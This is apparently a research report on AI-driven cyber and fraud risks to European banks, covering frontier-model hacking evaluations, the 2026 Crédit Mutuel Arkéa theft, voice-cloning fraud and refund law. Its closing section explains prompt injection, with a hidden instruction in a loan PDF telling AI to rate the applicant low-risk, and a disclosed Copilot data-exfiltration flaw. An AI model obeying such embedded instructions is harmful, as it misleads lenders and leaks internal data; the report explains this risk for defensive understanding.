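The results from curl support this doubt. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools on the code, which is among the most thoroughly checked in the world. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was more impressed. It rated the model as equal to elite human researchers, though the model did not find entirely new types of flaw.

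A bank's patching staff face much the same work whether a better model or a bigger budget produced the discoveries. If important patches rise to 3.6 times their old number, a team that used to handle 10 a month would have 36. The increase would be smaller where the software runs on a supplier's servers, because the supplier installs those patches.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a whole company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Models from the end of 2025 completed an average of 34% of it, or about 11 steps, and by mid-2026 the newest could finish it, according to the ESRB. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. But Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack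 well-defended systems.

By December the evidence for a large advance was stronger. Two models had solved the hardest network that AISI had built, and AISI had not planted a flaw in it for them to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded on 1 December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which urges all organisations to reconsider their risk. The models' success makes Epoch AI's June doubts about discovery less reassuring, but it came in a simulation, so it can't be used to calculate how often attacks on banks would succeed.

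### The attacks of autumn 2026

A week earlier, on 24 November, the NCSC had reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with software that security professionals had written to test their own networks. The AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

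However, the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, and the NCSC said the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker did not already have. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

The agency's two posts are compatible, because the November post is about criminals with cheap tools and the December post is about the best models. The ECB found that Chinese models take about four months to catch up on simpler tests, which suggests how quickly some of those abilities could reach criminals.

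The November post also suggests that, if attackers mainly use known weaknesses, a bank currently gains more from installing existing patches than from worrying about zero-days. This is reassuring only for banks that have done the basic work, and the ECB review that Walker reported suggests that most still have some of it to do.

On 5 December the FBI also warned, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), that attackers had used AI in campaigns against organisations around the world since at least October. The targets included government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure, and the attackers automated several stages of a break-in, from the first search for weaknesses to the theft of data. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI's title uses "super intelligence"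 because a US executive order requires that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The term does not mean that the attackers had a new kind of system. Skinner also reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools.

These agencies give no count more exact than "numerous" and "a marked rise", and both phrases cover many sectors at once. CERT-EU's findings about break-ins mainly concern EU institutions, Epoch AI's figures concern software organisations, and the ECB's attack records leave out much of the crime that banks face. The EBA's survey covers banks, but it counts attacks without separating those that used AI. The ESRB acknowledges that data on the real-world use of frontier models are limited.

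The evidence that AI-assisted attacks rose in autumn 2026 is fairly good, since two governments reported the rise from incidents they had handled or investigated. The claim that attacks on European banks also rose is inferred from other sectors. This is plausible because banks use much of the same software and hold money, but nobody has yet measured any such rise.

### Searching a bank's own software

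Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages. A bank can give a model the full source code of its mobile app, while an outsider usually sees only the finished product. The bank can also search before it releases a new version, when a flaw is easy to fix and puts no customer at risk. Jeffery Yong of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, lists faster discovery of flaws, detection of threats and response to incidents among the benefits. But in *When machines attack*, Yong (2026) also calls frontier models a "game changer" for attackers.

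A bank can start using AI to look for flaws in its software without Mythos. Before Anthropic's announcement, CERT-EU had built a system from publicly available models in which several AI agents examine an application, confirm which flaws are real and propose patches. The system consistently found exploitable vulnerabilities in professional-quality applications, which CERT-EU reported to those responsible for the software. CERT-EU pointed out that a well-resourced attacker could build something similar.

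How much the search helps depends on who owns the software. If the flaw is in the bank's own code, its programmers can fix it. If it is in a product the bank has bought, the bank has to tell the maker and wait for a fix, but it can meanwhile block the kind of traffic an attack would use. Some shared security services can set up this block within hours. In the earlier illustration, a bank that had an effective block in place by the second day would have no exposure, even if the patch took 14 days.

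The security company Palo Alto Networks has reported that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's testing for ways to break in within three weeks, though its account does not cover banks. Checking the results is slower. People have to do it because models sometimes report flaws that do not exist, misjudge how serious a flaw is or propose a patch that causes a new fault. If a model reports 200 possible flaws and an engineer needs half a day to check each one, the checking takes 100 working days. A small bank with two such engineers would need ten weeks before it could start repairs.

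## The theft from Crédit Mutuel Arkéa

On 4 November Crédit Mutuel Arkéa (2026), a French cooperative banking group based in Brest, announced that it had been the target of a cyberattack. Thieves had taken roughly €100 million. The theft happened in the same autumn as the rise in AI-assisted attacks that British and US agencies reported, and the group's chairman believes the thieves used AI.

The group includes the regional banks Crédit Mutuel de Bretagne and Crédit Mutuel du Sud-Ouest and the online bank Fortuneo. It is separate from Crédit Mutuel Alliance Fédérale, another banking group, as Le Monde Informatique's *Crédit Mutuel Arkéa victime d'un piratage de 118 M€* points out.

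### From the first breach to the announcement

On Tuesday 27 October the bank noticed signs that someone had broken into the systems of one of its outside providers. It cut its connection to the provider the same day and then told the authorities, according to *Julien Carmona Says Bank Cyber Attack Drained €100 Million* (Shaw, 2026). The thieves began sending money out of the bank on Sunday 1 November, and staff discovered the scale of the fraud on Tuesday morning. They then blocked outside access to the bank's systems, disconnected it from the interbank payment system, deleted fake accounts and changed credentials. Shaw attributes the discovery date to the bank but gives no source for the two earlier dates. The date of the first transfers is consistent with what an outside investigator saw.

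That investigator is an American researcher who traces stolen cryptocurrency under the pseudonym ZachXBT. On Monday 2 November he wrote on Telegram that an unnamed "EU entity" had lost more than $106 million. He added another $27 million the next day and named the bank overnight, according to Journal du Net's *Crédit Mutuel Arkéa reconnaît avoir subi une attaque informatique* (2026). The bank confirmed the attack on Wednesday. If Shaw's dates are right, he had used public transaction records to report the theft about a day before the bank understood how large it was. But his first post didn't name the victim, so it would have been of little use to the bank.

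On 3 November ZachXBT also suggested that the victim was covering up the theft. He wrote that the lack of disclosure had let thieves launder more than $30 million that police could have frozen (Muncaster, 2026, *Crédit Mutuel Arkéa Targeted in Reported $133m Heist*). According to Shaw's timeline, the bank discovered the scale of the theft only that morning, and it went public a day later. A bank can ask the police and cryptocurrency exchanges to freeze money without telling the public. The accusation would be more serious if Arkéa had been slow to contact the police and exchanges privately, but ZachXBT could not have known that from the blockchain.

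The thieves made the first transfers five days after the provider's breach, and cutting the connection had not kept them out. They may already have moved from the provider's platform into the bank's own network, or had credentials that still worked. According to Shaw, the bank said it had no reason at that point to believe that anyone had stolen data to help them break into its systems. If the thieves did use stolen credentials, replacing those credentials on 27 October might have prevented the theft.

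### How the money left

In an FAQ that Muncaster quotes, the bank said the thieves sent money from its own account to other banks, potentially allowing them to convert it into cryptocurrency. The thieves did not use customers' accounts.

When a customer transfers €500, the bank normally takes €500 from the customer's account and pays the same amount to the recipient's bank. If a thief creates a fake account with an invented balance and orders a transfer from it, the bank still pays the recipient's bank but has no real customer to charge, so it bears the loss. This could be how the thieves stole money through fake accounts while customers, according to the bank, lost nothing. But this is a guess, because by mid-November the bank had not explained how the thieves generated false account numbers or got the access they needed to make payments.

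The thieves used instant transfers, which reach the recipient's bank within seconds at any hour. An ordinary transfer ordered on a Sunday usually waits until the next working day, so staff have some time to cancel it. The first of November is also a public holiday in France, so fewer people may have been watching. Shaw reported that the chairman, Julien Carmona, said instant transfers go through fewer security checks than traditional ones.

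ZachXBT could see only the next stage, in which someone withdrew the money from several cryptocurrency exchanges. The withdrawals were in USDC and USDT, digital tokens whose value follows the US dollar, according to TechRadar's *French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa hit in cyberattack*. The thieves quickly swapped USDC for ether, another cryptocurrency. Thieves have a good reason to swap quickly, because the companies that issue USDC and USDT can freeze individual holdings, whereas ether has no issuer that can. The thieves also moved money between blockchains and converted some of it into Monero, which is designed to be hard to trace.

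ZachXBT dated the first $106 million of withdrawals, about 80% of the $133 million he eventually counted, to 1 November. Even if the bank had discovered the fraud on Monday morning, most of the money would already have left the exchanges. To stop a theft this fast, a bank needs automatic checks that hold suspicious payments within seconds, though they will sometimes hold genuine payments too.

### What happened to customers

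Early reports suggested that Fortuneo's customers might have lost money. Le Figaro reported that the thieves had got in through the online bank, and the journalist Grégory Raymond wrote that a network had emptied accounts there, according to L'Internaute's *Cyberattaque au Crédit Mutuel* (2026). TechRadar reported that the bank denied the thieves had got in through Fortuneo and said the attack had not affected Fortuneo's systems or its customers' accounts.

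The denial that customers lost money is fairly credible, because any who had could have contradicted it. Outsiders have no similar way to check the denial about the route the thieves took.

Customers did face delays, partly because of the bank's own emergency measures. Journal du Net reported that the bank had suspended some transactions to stop the theft, and that transfers were among the services still unavailable on the afternoon of 4 November. A customer might have paid that week's rent late without losing any money. The bank also told customers to watch for phishing that exploited news of the attack.

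### How much the thieves took

On 4 November a spokesperson declined to tell Bloomberg how much the thieves had stolen, in a story that appeared as Claims Journal's *Cyberattackers Drain Money From French Bank Credit Mutuel Arkea* (2026). AFP wrote the next day that the loss could exceed €100 million, in Boursorama's *Crédit Mutuel Arkéa : les questions en suspens après la cyberattaque* (2026). The figures in circulation do not all measure the same thing:

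| Date | Amount | Who gave it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November | more than $106 million (about €94 million) | ZachXBT | Withdrawals from cryptocurrency exchanges |
| 3 November | more than $133 million (about €118 million) | ZachXBT | The same, with further withdrawals |
| 5 November | possibly more than €100 million | AFP | The bank's loss |
| By 16 November | about €100 million | The bank, according to Shaw | Money drained from its accounts |

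Many news outlets repeated the €118 million figure, but this does not make it more reliable, because several of them cited the Breton newspaper Le Télégramme, which had taken it from ZachXBT.

The bank did not quite confirm the $133 million figure either. It said that it could "simply validate the order of magnitude", which would also be true of a loss of €80 million. TechRadar treated this as confirmation of a theft of around $133 million, and *Cyberattaque au Crédit Mutuel Arkéa* (Musset, 2026) reported that the bank acknowledged the sum could reach €118 million.

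ZachXBT's total of €118 million is higher than Arkéa's €100 million, which is odd because his should be the smaller one. If a bank or an exchange froze some of the money before the thieves could withdraw it as cryptocurrency, Arkéa's count would include that money but his would not. He may have included withdrawals unrelated to Arkéa, or Arkéa may have subtracted money it had already frozen. Arkéa's figure may also be a rough one.

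The bank may recover some of the money. It said that some funds had been frozen and that it was trying to recover more, but the statements Muncaster quotes give no amount. The exchanges Kraken and Crypto.com reportedly restricted accounts linked to the transfers, according to Le Monde Informatique, which added that nothing suggested the thieves had broken into the exchanges. Whatever the thieves converted into Monero will be especially hard to trace.

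The bank can afford the loss. Crédit Mutuel Arkéa's *FY 2025 annual results* (2026) reports a net profit of €450 million for 2025, so €100 million is about 22% of a year's profit. Recoveries, insurance or tax relief could reduce the final cost. The bank said the amount did not threaten its financial strength, according to Xinhua's *French banking group Credit Mutuel Arkea hit by cyberattack* (2026).

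The theft equals about a seventh of European banks' total ICT losses for 2025 in the EBA's data, and it cost as much as some 3,600 average ICT events. Adding it to the 2025 figures would raise the average loss per new event from about €28,000 to €32,000. A few very large cases can therefore move the average considerably, even if the other 26,000 events stay the same.

If Arkéa answers the EBA's survey, the theft counts as one serious attack at one bank, the same as a denial-of-service attack that causes a major incident but no loss.

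### Whether the thieves used AI

Carmona is the main source for the claim that the attackers used AI. He told AFP on 12 November that the attack was unprecedented in its sophistication and a new kind of robbery, according to Boursorama's *Arkéa : le président décrit une cyberattaque "inédite en termes de sophistication"* (2026). Shaw reports that Carmona thought AI was very likely involved and described a highly organised, well-equipped criminal group supported by advanced AI. But the bank had provided no evidence of this by 16 November, and no group had claimed responsibility.

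Carmona probably knows more about the attack than anyone outside the investigation. But he has an obvious interest in describing it as unprecedented, because a bank looks less careless if its attackers had an extraordinary tool. He also called AI's involvement "very likely" rather than established.

The sophistication of the Arkéa theft is weak evidence that the thieves used AI, because a skilled group could have planned it without AI. In February 2016, long before language models could write useful attack software, thieves broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank, sent false payment orders in its name and stole $81 million.

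Speed would not show whether the thieves used AI either, because an ordinary program can send thousands of payment orders or split money among hundreds of cryptocurrency addresses, and criminals have used such programs for years. The posts by ZachXBT that Muncaster quotes do not mention AI. ZachXBT ruled out the Lazarus Group, the North Korean hackers behind many large cryptocurrency thefts, but that does not show which tools the thieves used.

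Better evidence could come from the attackers' own tools and accounts. Investigators might find a server where an AI agent had logged its steps, or an AI company might find that someone had used its model to study the provider's platform. If the thieves used AI only to write a convincing email to one of the provider's employees, it may have left no trace, so the lack of published evidence does not show that they worked without AI.

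How the thieves used AI would also matter. The case would strongly support the EBA's concern about frontier models if a model found a flaw in the provider's platform that human attackers had missed. But if the thieves only used it to translate messages among themselves, they could probably have managed without it. Carmona's statement, as Shaw reports it, fits both possibilities, so for now the case adds little to the evidence that AI makes attacks on banks more likely to succeed.

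### The provider's part in the attack

The evidence that a technology provider was involved is stronger, because the bank itself said the attackers came through a service provider's platform. TechRadar reported that the bank would not name the provider. The statement could also serve the bank's interests by shifting some of the blame, but it is more specific than the claim about AI, and the provider or investigators could contradict it.

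Arkéa could have installed every patch on its own computers within a day and still been open to an attack through the provider. It could also have blocked the provider's connection from reaching any system that can create accounts or send payments. Whether the provider needed that access is one of the most important open questions in the case.

The EBA's November warning was about a disruption at one of the main providers spreading to many banks, whereas the known damage at Arkéa was limited to one banking group. Arkéa was also able to cut off the provider on the day it found the breach, which would be much harder with a cloud company that ran its payment system.

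The case would come closer to the EBA's scenario if the provider also served other banks. If it had similar connections to twenty banks, for example, the thieves might have been able to try the same method at each one, and the other nineteen would have needed a warning on 27 October, five days before the first money left Arkéa. If Arkéa was the provider's only banking client, the theft would still be a serious failure of supplier security, but it would provide almost no evidence about the danger of many banks relying on the same company.

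## Payment fraud with AI-written messages and cloned voices

The thieves at Crédit Mutuel Arkéa took the bank's own money, but payment fraud more often takes customers' money, and many of them never get it back. Banks and other payment companies in the EEA reported €4.2 billion of fraudulent payments in 2024, 17% more than in 2023, according to the EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). The figures don't separate out fraud that used AI, so any estimate of AI's contribution depends on other evidence.

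### Stolen credentials and authorised payments

A customer of a Polish bank was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link that appeared to come from the sales platform. The link led to a copy of her bank's website, where she typed in her login details. The fraudster used them to transfer about €700 out of her account, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Payment services* (2026).

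This is fraud with stolen credentials, in which the fraudster places the payment order. In authorised payment fraud, the customer is tricked into placing it. For example, a caller claiming to work for the bank's security department tells a customer to move her savings to a "safe" account that he controls. She logs in on her own phone with her own password and approves the transfer.

The same lie can lead to a payment made by the thief or one made by the deceived customer, but the two frauds require different defences. A code sent to the customer's phone can stop a thief who has only her password, but not a customer who believes she is protecting her savings. Who bears the loss also depends largely on who ordered the payment.

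The EBA and ECB record authorised payment fraud as "manipulation of the payer". In 2024 it made up 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers (payments from one bank account to another), up from 65% in 2023. These shares and the totals imply that manipulated transfers grew by roughly €540 million in a year, about nine-tenths of the increase in all payment fraud. Manipulation accounts for less than a tenth of card fraud, where criminals mostly use stolen cards or card details.

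### Where AI comes in

A language model can write a text message in fluent Dutch for a gang with no Dutch speaker, or adapt one story for each of a thousand recipients. It can also keep a conversation going. In romance fraud, the criminal builds a false relationship before asking for money. Investigators have noticed more AI-generated messages and pictures in these cases, according to City of London Police's *Romance fraud costs UK victims £102 million as cases rise sharply*.

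Criminals need only about ten seconds of audio, perhaps from a social media post, to clone someone's voice convincingly, according to INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026). INTERPOL took this from the security company Group-IB, which sells protection against such attacks. A father might send money to a caller who sounds like his daughter. A fraudster could also clone the father's voice to phone his bank. The City of London Police reported that some British victims believe criminals got past telephone banking checks in this way.

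The fraudster also needs an account to receive the money. Many banks open accounts online after comparing a picture of an identity document with a photo or video of the applicant. INTERPOL reports that sellers on the dark web offer "synthetic identity kits" containing AI-generated video avatars, cloned voices and biometric data. If a fraudster uses a kit to pass the bank's checks, the account is in the name of someone who does not exist, so police who trace the money to it have no account holder to question.

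Fraudsters do not need a frontier model to write messages or clone voices, so restricting access to a model such as Mythos Preview would do little to prevent these frauds, although it may delay attacks on software.

### A fake celebrity and a cloned minister

The City of London Police describe a victim who saw a social media video in which a celebrity appeared to promote an investment. After the victim invested, a trading platform showed apparent profits, and the fraudsters encouraged further payments. The victim later found warnings that the video was probably AI-generated and linked to a scam.

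The video won the victim's trust, but the false profits probably did more to prompt the later payments. Fraudsters have run fake trading platforms for years without AI. The police did not publish the amount lost, and they could not know whether an ordinary advertisement would also have persuaded the victim to invest. The bank had no way of knowing about the video, but it might have noticed several payments to a new recipient.

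In a better-known case, in February 2025, fraudsters apparently used AI to clone the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto. The caller asked prominent business people for money to free kidnapped journalists and promised that the Bank of Italy would repay them. Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent almost €1 million. Italian police traced the money to a Dutch account and froze it, which they could do without proving that AI was used.

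### Fraud rates by type of payment

The €4.2 billion was about 0.002% of the value of all payments, or 2 cents for every €1,000. The EBA (2025) called this rate stable, but the rounding can hide a large change, because 0.0016% and 0.0024% both round to 0.002%.

The rates differ widely between types of payment. The amounts below for cash withdrawals and e-money are the number of frauds multiplied by their average size.

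| Payment type | Fraud in 2024 | Share of payment value | Average fraudulent payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit transfers | €2.5 billion | 0.001% | €2,155 |
| Cards | €1.3 billion | 0.033% | €76 |
| Cash withdrawals | about €135 million | 0.010% | €363 |
| Direct debits | €112 million | 0.001% | €1,516 |
| E-money, such as prepaid balances | about €102 million | 0.018% | €105 |

Credit transfers look very safe partly because the total includes large payments between companies. The fraud rate for household transfers is probably higher than 0.001%. Customers who fall for a scam also lose far more by transfer than by card, on average.

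Since 2020, EU law has required *strong customer authentication* for most electronic payments, with many exemptions. The customer has to give two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a fingerprint on a registered phone. In 2024, card payments within the EEA had twice the fraud rate when made without this authentication as when made with it. The card fraud rate was also 17 times higher for payments to recipients outside the EEA, where the law may not require authentication of this kind, than for domestic payments.

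These comparisons suggest that requiring strong authentication works against stolen credentials, although foreign payments may be riskier for other reasons too. Credit transfers, however, had higher fraud rates when banks used strong authentication. The EBA and ECB say this is because banks tend to use it for larger and riskier transfers. Fraudsters can also deceive customers into supplying both proofs themselves.

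Strong authentication may have pushed criminals towards deceiving customers, since a stolen password was no longer enough. The share of credit transfer fraud that involved manipulating the payer rose from 57% in the first half of 2022 to 62% in the second, and reached 76% by the end of 2024. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November 2022, so generative AI can hardly explain the start of the rise, though it may have contributed to the rest.

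Newer national figures are mixed. Austria's central bank, OeNB (2026), recorded fraud losses of €50.8 million in the first half of 2026, 12% more than a year earlier but 27% less than in the second half of 2025. Fraudulent payments in Ireland rose by 27% in 2025, to €179 million, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026). The number of fraudulent card payments in the euro area hardly changed between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026). If AI is increasing fraud, the effect varies by country and type of payment.

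### How much fraud is due to AI

The most direct count comes from the City of London Police, the UK's lead police force for fraud. In the financial year 2025/26 they received 956 reports in which victims identified AI as a factor, up from 193 the year before. Reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Investment fraud made up the largest share of these reports.

The count relies on victims to report the use of AI, so it misses the most convincing fakes. Someone who never doubts a cloned voice will not mention AI to the police. Other victims may blame AI for a video that a person edited by hand. When a victim does report AI, the police count the losses in that case as linked to AI, even if AI only produced the first message.

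The count can also rise because more victims recognise AI fakes. Suppose 10,000 victims encountered them each year, but the share who recognised them rose from 2% to 10%. The count would rise from 200 to 1,000, close to the actual increase, with no increase in AI fraud. The UK also replaced its reporting service, Action Fraud, with a new one in December 2025, which may have changed what victims reported.

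The AI-linked cases are a small part of the recorded total. Britons made 34,673 reports of investment fraud in 2025 and lost £879.8 million, according to City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million every day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026). Even if all 956 AI-linked reports concerned investment fraud, they would equal 2.8% of those reports and 1.1% of the losses, though the two periods differ by three months. The police count is closer to a minimum than to an estimate, because victims may not recognise that AI was used. If they recognised only one AI case in ten, and the other cases involved similar losses, the share of losses would be 11%.

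INTERPOL goes much further, rating the global risk from financial fraud as high and expecting a significant increase over the next three to five years, mainly because AI tools are becoming more available and fraud is cheap to start. It based the rating on answers from police forces in its member countries, which know a great deal about current crime but were asked to predict how fraud would develop.

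In its press release, INTERPOL (2026) stated that AI-enhanced fraud is "4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods". The full assessment calls this an estimate and cites a report on cryptocurrency scams by the company Chainalysis, so it may not apply to bank transfers. The figure also may not measure the effect of AI. For example, a large gang with AI tools could earn €4.5 million and a small gang without them €1 million, even if the tools added nothing to the large gang's earnings.

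INTERPOL also warned that AI agents can plan and carry out whole fraud campaigns, including breaking into systems, choosing valuable data and calculating a ransom. This is extortion of an organisation, which is very different from persuading a customer to make a transfer.

The UK's National Assessment Centre also found that fraudsters increasingly use generative AI, along with ready-made fraud products and social engineering. The evidence that AI-assisted fraud is growing is fairly strong, because several agencies see it in their cases, but none of them has a good estimate of how much more money criminals steal because of AI.

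### Detecting fraud with AI

Banks also use AI to detect fraud. A bank trains a model on past payments that it knows were honest or fraudulent, and the model learns which combinations of details tend to indicate fraud. A €3,000 payment or a new recipient is unremarkable on its own, but €3,000 sent to a new recipient at 2 a.m. from a phone the customer has never used would get a high risk score. The bank blocks or delays payments that score above a set threshold, or asks the customer to confirm them.

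Fraud is so rare that even an accurate detection system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 200 are fraudulent, and its system catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest payments. The system would catch 180 frauds, miss 20 and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 29 would be a real fraud.

The table shows the same invented system applied to the actual fraud rates in 2024, which were about 154 per million card payments and about 20 per million credit transfers.

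| Fraudulent payments per million | Frauds found | False alarms | Share of alerts that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (illustration) | 180 | 5,000 | 3.5% |
| 154 (cards) | 139 | 5,000 | 2.7% |
| 20 (credit transfers) | 18 | 5,000 | 0.4% |

A bank can raise the threshold for flagging payments to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more frauds. The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does. Missing a scam can cost a customer her savings, which is much worse than the annoyance of having a legitimate €20 payment delayed. Banks can therefore justify more false alarms on large transfers than on small card payments.

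Authorised payment fraud is particularly hard to detect because the customer uses her own phone and password. Asking her to confirm the payment may not help, as the caller may have told her to expect the question. The bank has to rely on other signs, such as an unusually large transfer or a phone call during the payment. The recipient's bank may notice that a new account receives money from several strangers and passes it on within minutes. The two banks can combine these signs only if they share information quickly.

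The published figures do not measure how well banks' AI performs, but they offer limited evidence about risk scoring in general. EU rules let banks with low fraud rates skip strong authentication for remote payments that they judge to be low-risk. In the second half of 2024, fraud made up about 0.08% of the value of remote card payments exempted in this way, compared with 0.091% for all remote card payments in 2024. The payments that banks had judged to be low-risk were only slightly safer than average. This does not prove that the scoring was poor, because exempted payments lack the protection of a second proof of identity and fraudsters may target them on purpose.

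INTERPOL wrote that deepfakes and automated models had made traditional detection methods "largely ineffective". European card figures do not support a claim that broad, since card fraud grew by only 4% in 2024. The claim is more plausible for authorised payments, where fraud grew much faster. The EBA also concluded that manipulation of payers will require new countermeasures.

### Who bears the loss

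Users of payment services bore about €2.5 billion of the recorded losses in 2024, while the payment companies that reported the losses bore €829 million. Users bore 38% of card losses but about 85% of losses on credit transfers.

EU law protects customers much better against payments they did not authorise. In the Polish case, the bank refused a refund because it thought the customer had been grossly negligent with her login details. On 15 October 2026 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that this was not a valid reason. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after it learns of it. It can refuse only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the national authority. It can later try to recover the money from the customer, but must prove gross negligence.

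The ruling matters most for customers who need the money right away. A customer who is refunded the next day can still pay her rent while the bank decides whether to pursue her. Before the ruling, a bank that refused a refund could leave her without the money throughout a court case.

If the customer approved the payment, however, the bank usually does not have to refund it. Some banks may also treat every payment with two valid proofs of identity as authorised, even if a fraudster obtained both. The EBA and ECB suggest that narrow national interpretations like this may help explain why users bear so much of the loss. They also point out that Austrian payment companies bore about 40% of credit transfer losses, while in most countries users bore more than 80%.

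### The EU's new payment rules

The planned Payment Services Regulation would change this for one kind of authorised fraud. If a fraudster poses as the customer's bank, the bank would have to refund the victim within 15 business days, subject to conditions, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The victim would have to report the fraud to the police and the bank.

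As of early December 2026, the regulation is close to adoption. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved the rules on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December. Banks will then have a transition period before most of the rules apply, so the rules will not help someone who falls for a fake bank call this Christmas.

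The regulation also extends a check on the recipient's name to every transfer. The customer enters a name and an account number (IBAN), and her bank asks the recipient's bank whether they match. Most banks in the euro area have had to offer this check since October 2025. It works well if a fraudster has replaced the account number on a builder's genuine invoice, because the builder's name will not match the new account. The check is less effective if the fraudster gives the victim the account holder's real name and a story to explain it, or has used forged documents to open an account in a convincing name.

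Under the agreement that Parliament and the Council reached in November 2025, an online platform that knows about fraudulent content and fails to remove it can become liable to a bank that has refunded the victim. Companies will also have to show that they are authorised to offer financial services before advertising them on very large platforms. This check could have stopped an advertisement like the fake celebrity video if the fraudsters had paid to promote it, but it would not apply to a video in an ordinary post.

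### The dispute over liability

Banking associations argue that broad refund rights would make customers less careful and attract criminals who stage scams to claim refunds. They also point out that many frauds begin with a social media post or a phone call, which the bank cannot see. They want platforms and telecoms companies to pay their share.

Consumer groups such as BEUC, which represents national consumer organisations at EU level, have called for stronger refund rights. They argue that ordinary people cannot be expected to recognise a professional fraud, and AI strengthens that argument. Advice to look for spelling mistakes is of little use against messages written by a language model, and voice cloning makes it risky to trust a caller who sounds familiar. Banks can also compare millions of payments, which customers cannot do.

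Liability also affects how much banks spend on detection. Suppose a new system costs a bank €10 million a year and prevents €40 million of losses on credit transfers. If the bank bears 15% of those losses, the system saves it €6 million, which is less than the system costs. If the bank has to refund half of them, it saves €20 million. The bank might buy the system anyway to protect its reputation, but a duty to refund gives it a direct financial reason.

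The banks' concern that refunds could make customers careless is reasonable, but it applies more to some frauds than others. Few people would knowingly risk their savings because a refund might arrive three weeks later, but customers might take more risks with small purchases from unknown sellers. Since October 2024, the UK has required banks to refund most victims of authorised payment fraud up to £85,000 per case, with an exception for gross negligence. The EU's planned right to a refund is much narrower.

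Ireland's central bank called on banks and technology companies to be more proactive, The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026) reported in September. Over one in ten people in Ireland said they had been victims of fraud in 2025, compared with 3.9% in 2019, according to The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026).

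The planned right to a refund applies when a fraudster pretends to be the victim's bank, so it would not cover many of the frauds in which victims report AI. Moratti's caller posed as a minister, and the British video appeared to show a celebrity recommending an investment. The platform's liability would not help these victims directly either, because the platform compensates a bank that has already paid a refund.

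## Banks' own AI and their dependence on a few technology providers

Fraud detection is one of the older uses of AI in banking. Christine Lagarde told an ESRB conference in Frankfurt that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks now also use generative AI, which produces text, program code or pictures on request, according to The Brussels Times. The ECB dates her speech, *Where AI risks meet* (2026), to 1 October.

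### How much banks leave to AI

Lagarde's figure includes every bank that uses generative AI for anything, so a bank where fifty lawyers summarise contracts with a chatbot counts the same as one that has built a language model into every branch. The figure excludes the smaller banks that national authorities supervise.

Lagarde said that most current uses of AI involve limited autonomy. For example, a model drafts a reply to a customer's complaint, and an employee corrects the draft and sends it. If the draft gives the wrong interest rate, the employee can fix it before it affects the customer. An AI agent could instead look up the account, decide that a refund is due and pay it. Lagarde said that agents were starting to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies and searching for weaknesses in the systems that trading depends on.

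In a survey this year, 5% of asset managers said they had given AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over trades or investment recommendations. This is the best figure on AI autonomy, but it doesn't cover banks. It also combines trades with recommendations, although a recommendation that a human can reject is much less risky than a trade. And because it counts firms rather than the money they manage, the 5% could manage a tiny or a large part of Europe's investments.

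Central bankers expect banks' AI to become more autonomous. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) described agentic AI as transforming cyber risk, markets and payments. Lagarde predicted in Vienna on 14 September that AI would be clearing bank payments within a few years (Stan, 2026, *Lagarde*). If she is right, mistakes will become harder to undo. An instant transfer is harder to recover than a badly written letter is to correct, as the theft at Crédit Mutuel Arkéa showed.

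### Weaknesses that a bank's AI adds

**Data leaks** can happen without an attacker. An AI assistant for bank staff typically searches the bank's documents and gives the relevant passages to a model, which uses them to write an answer. If the search includes files the employee isn't permitted to see, a branch employee who asks about mortgage arrears could receive details of a neighbour's debts. The bank can prevent this by checking the employee's permissions before the search, because the model cannot reveal a passage it never received. The bank has less control over an employee who pastes a customer's file into a public chatbot.

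**Hidden instructions** are harder to prevent. A language model receives the bank's instructions and the document as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish between them. A company applying for a loan could submit a PDF containing an instruction for any AI system to rate it as low-risk, written in white letters on a white background. The loan officer would not see the instruction, but the model would read it and might follow it. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

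In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office AI assistant that large companies buy. An attacker could email an employee hidden instructions, and Copilot could later pass internal data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

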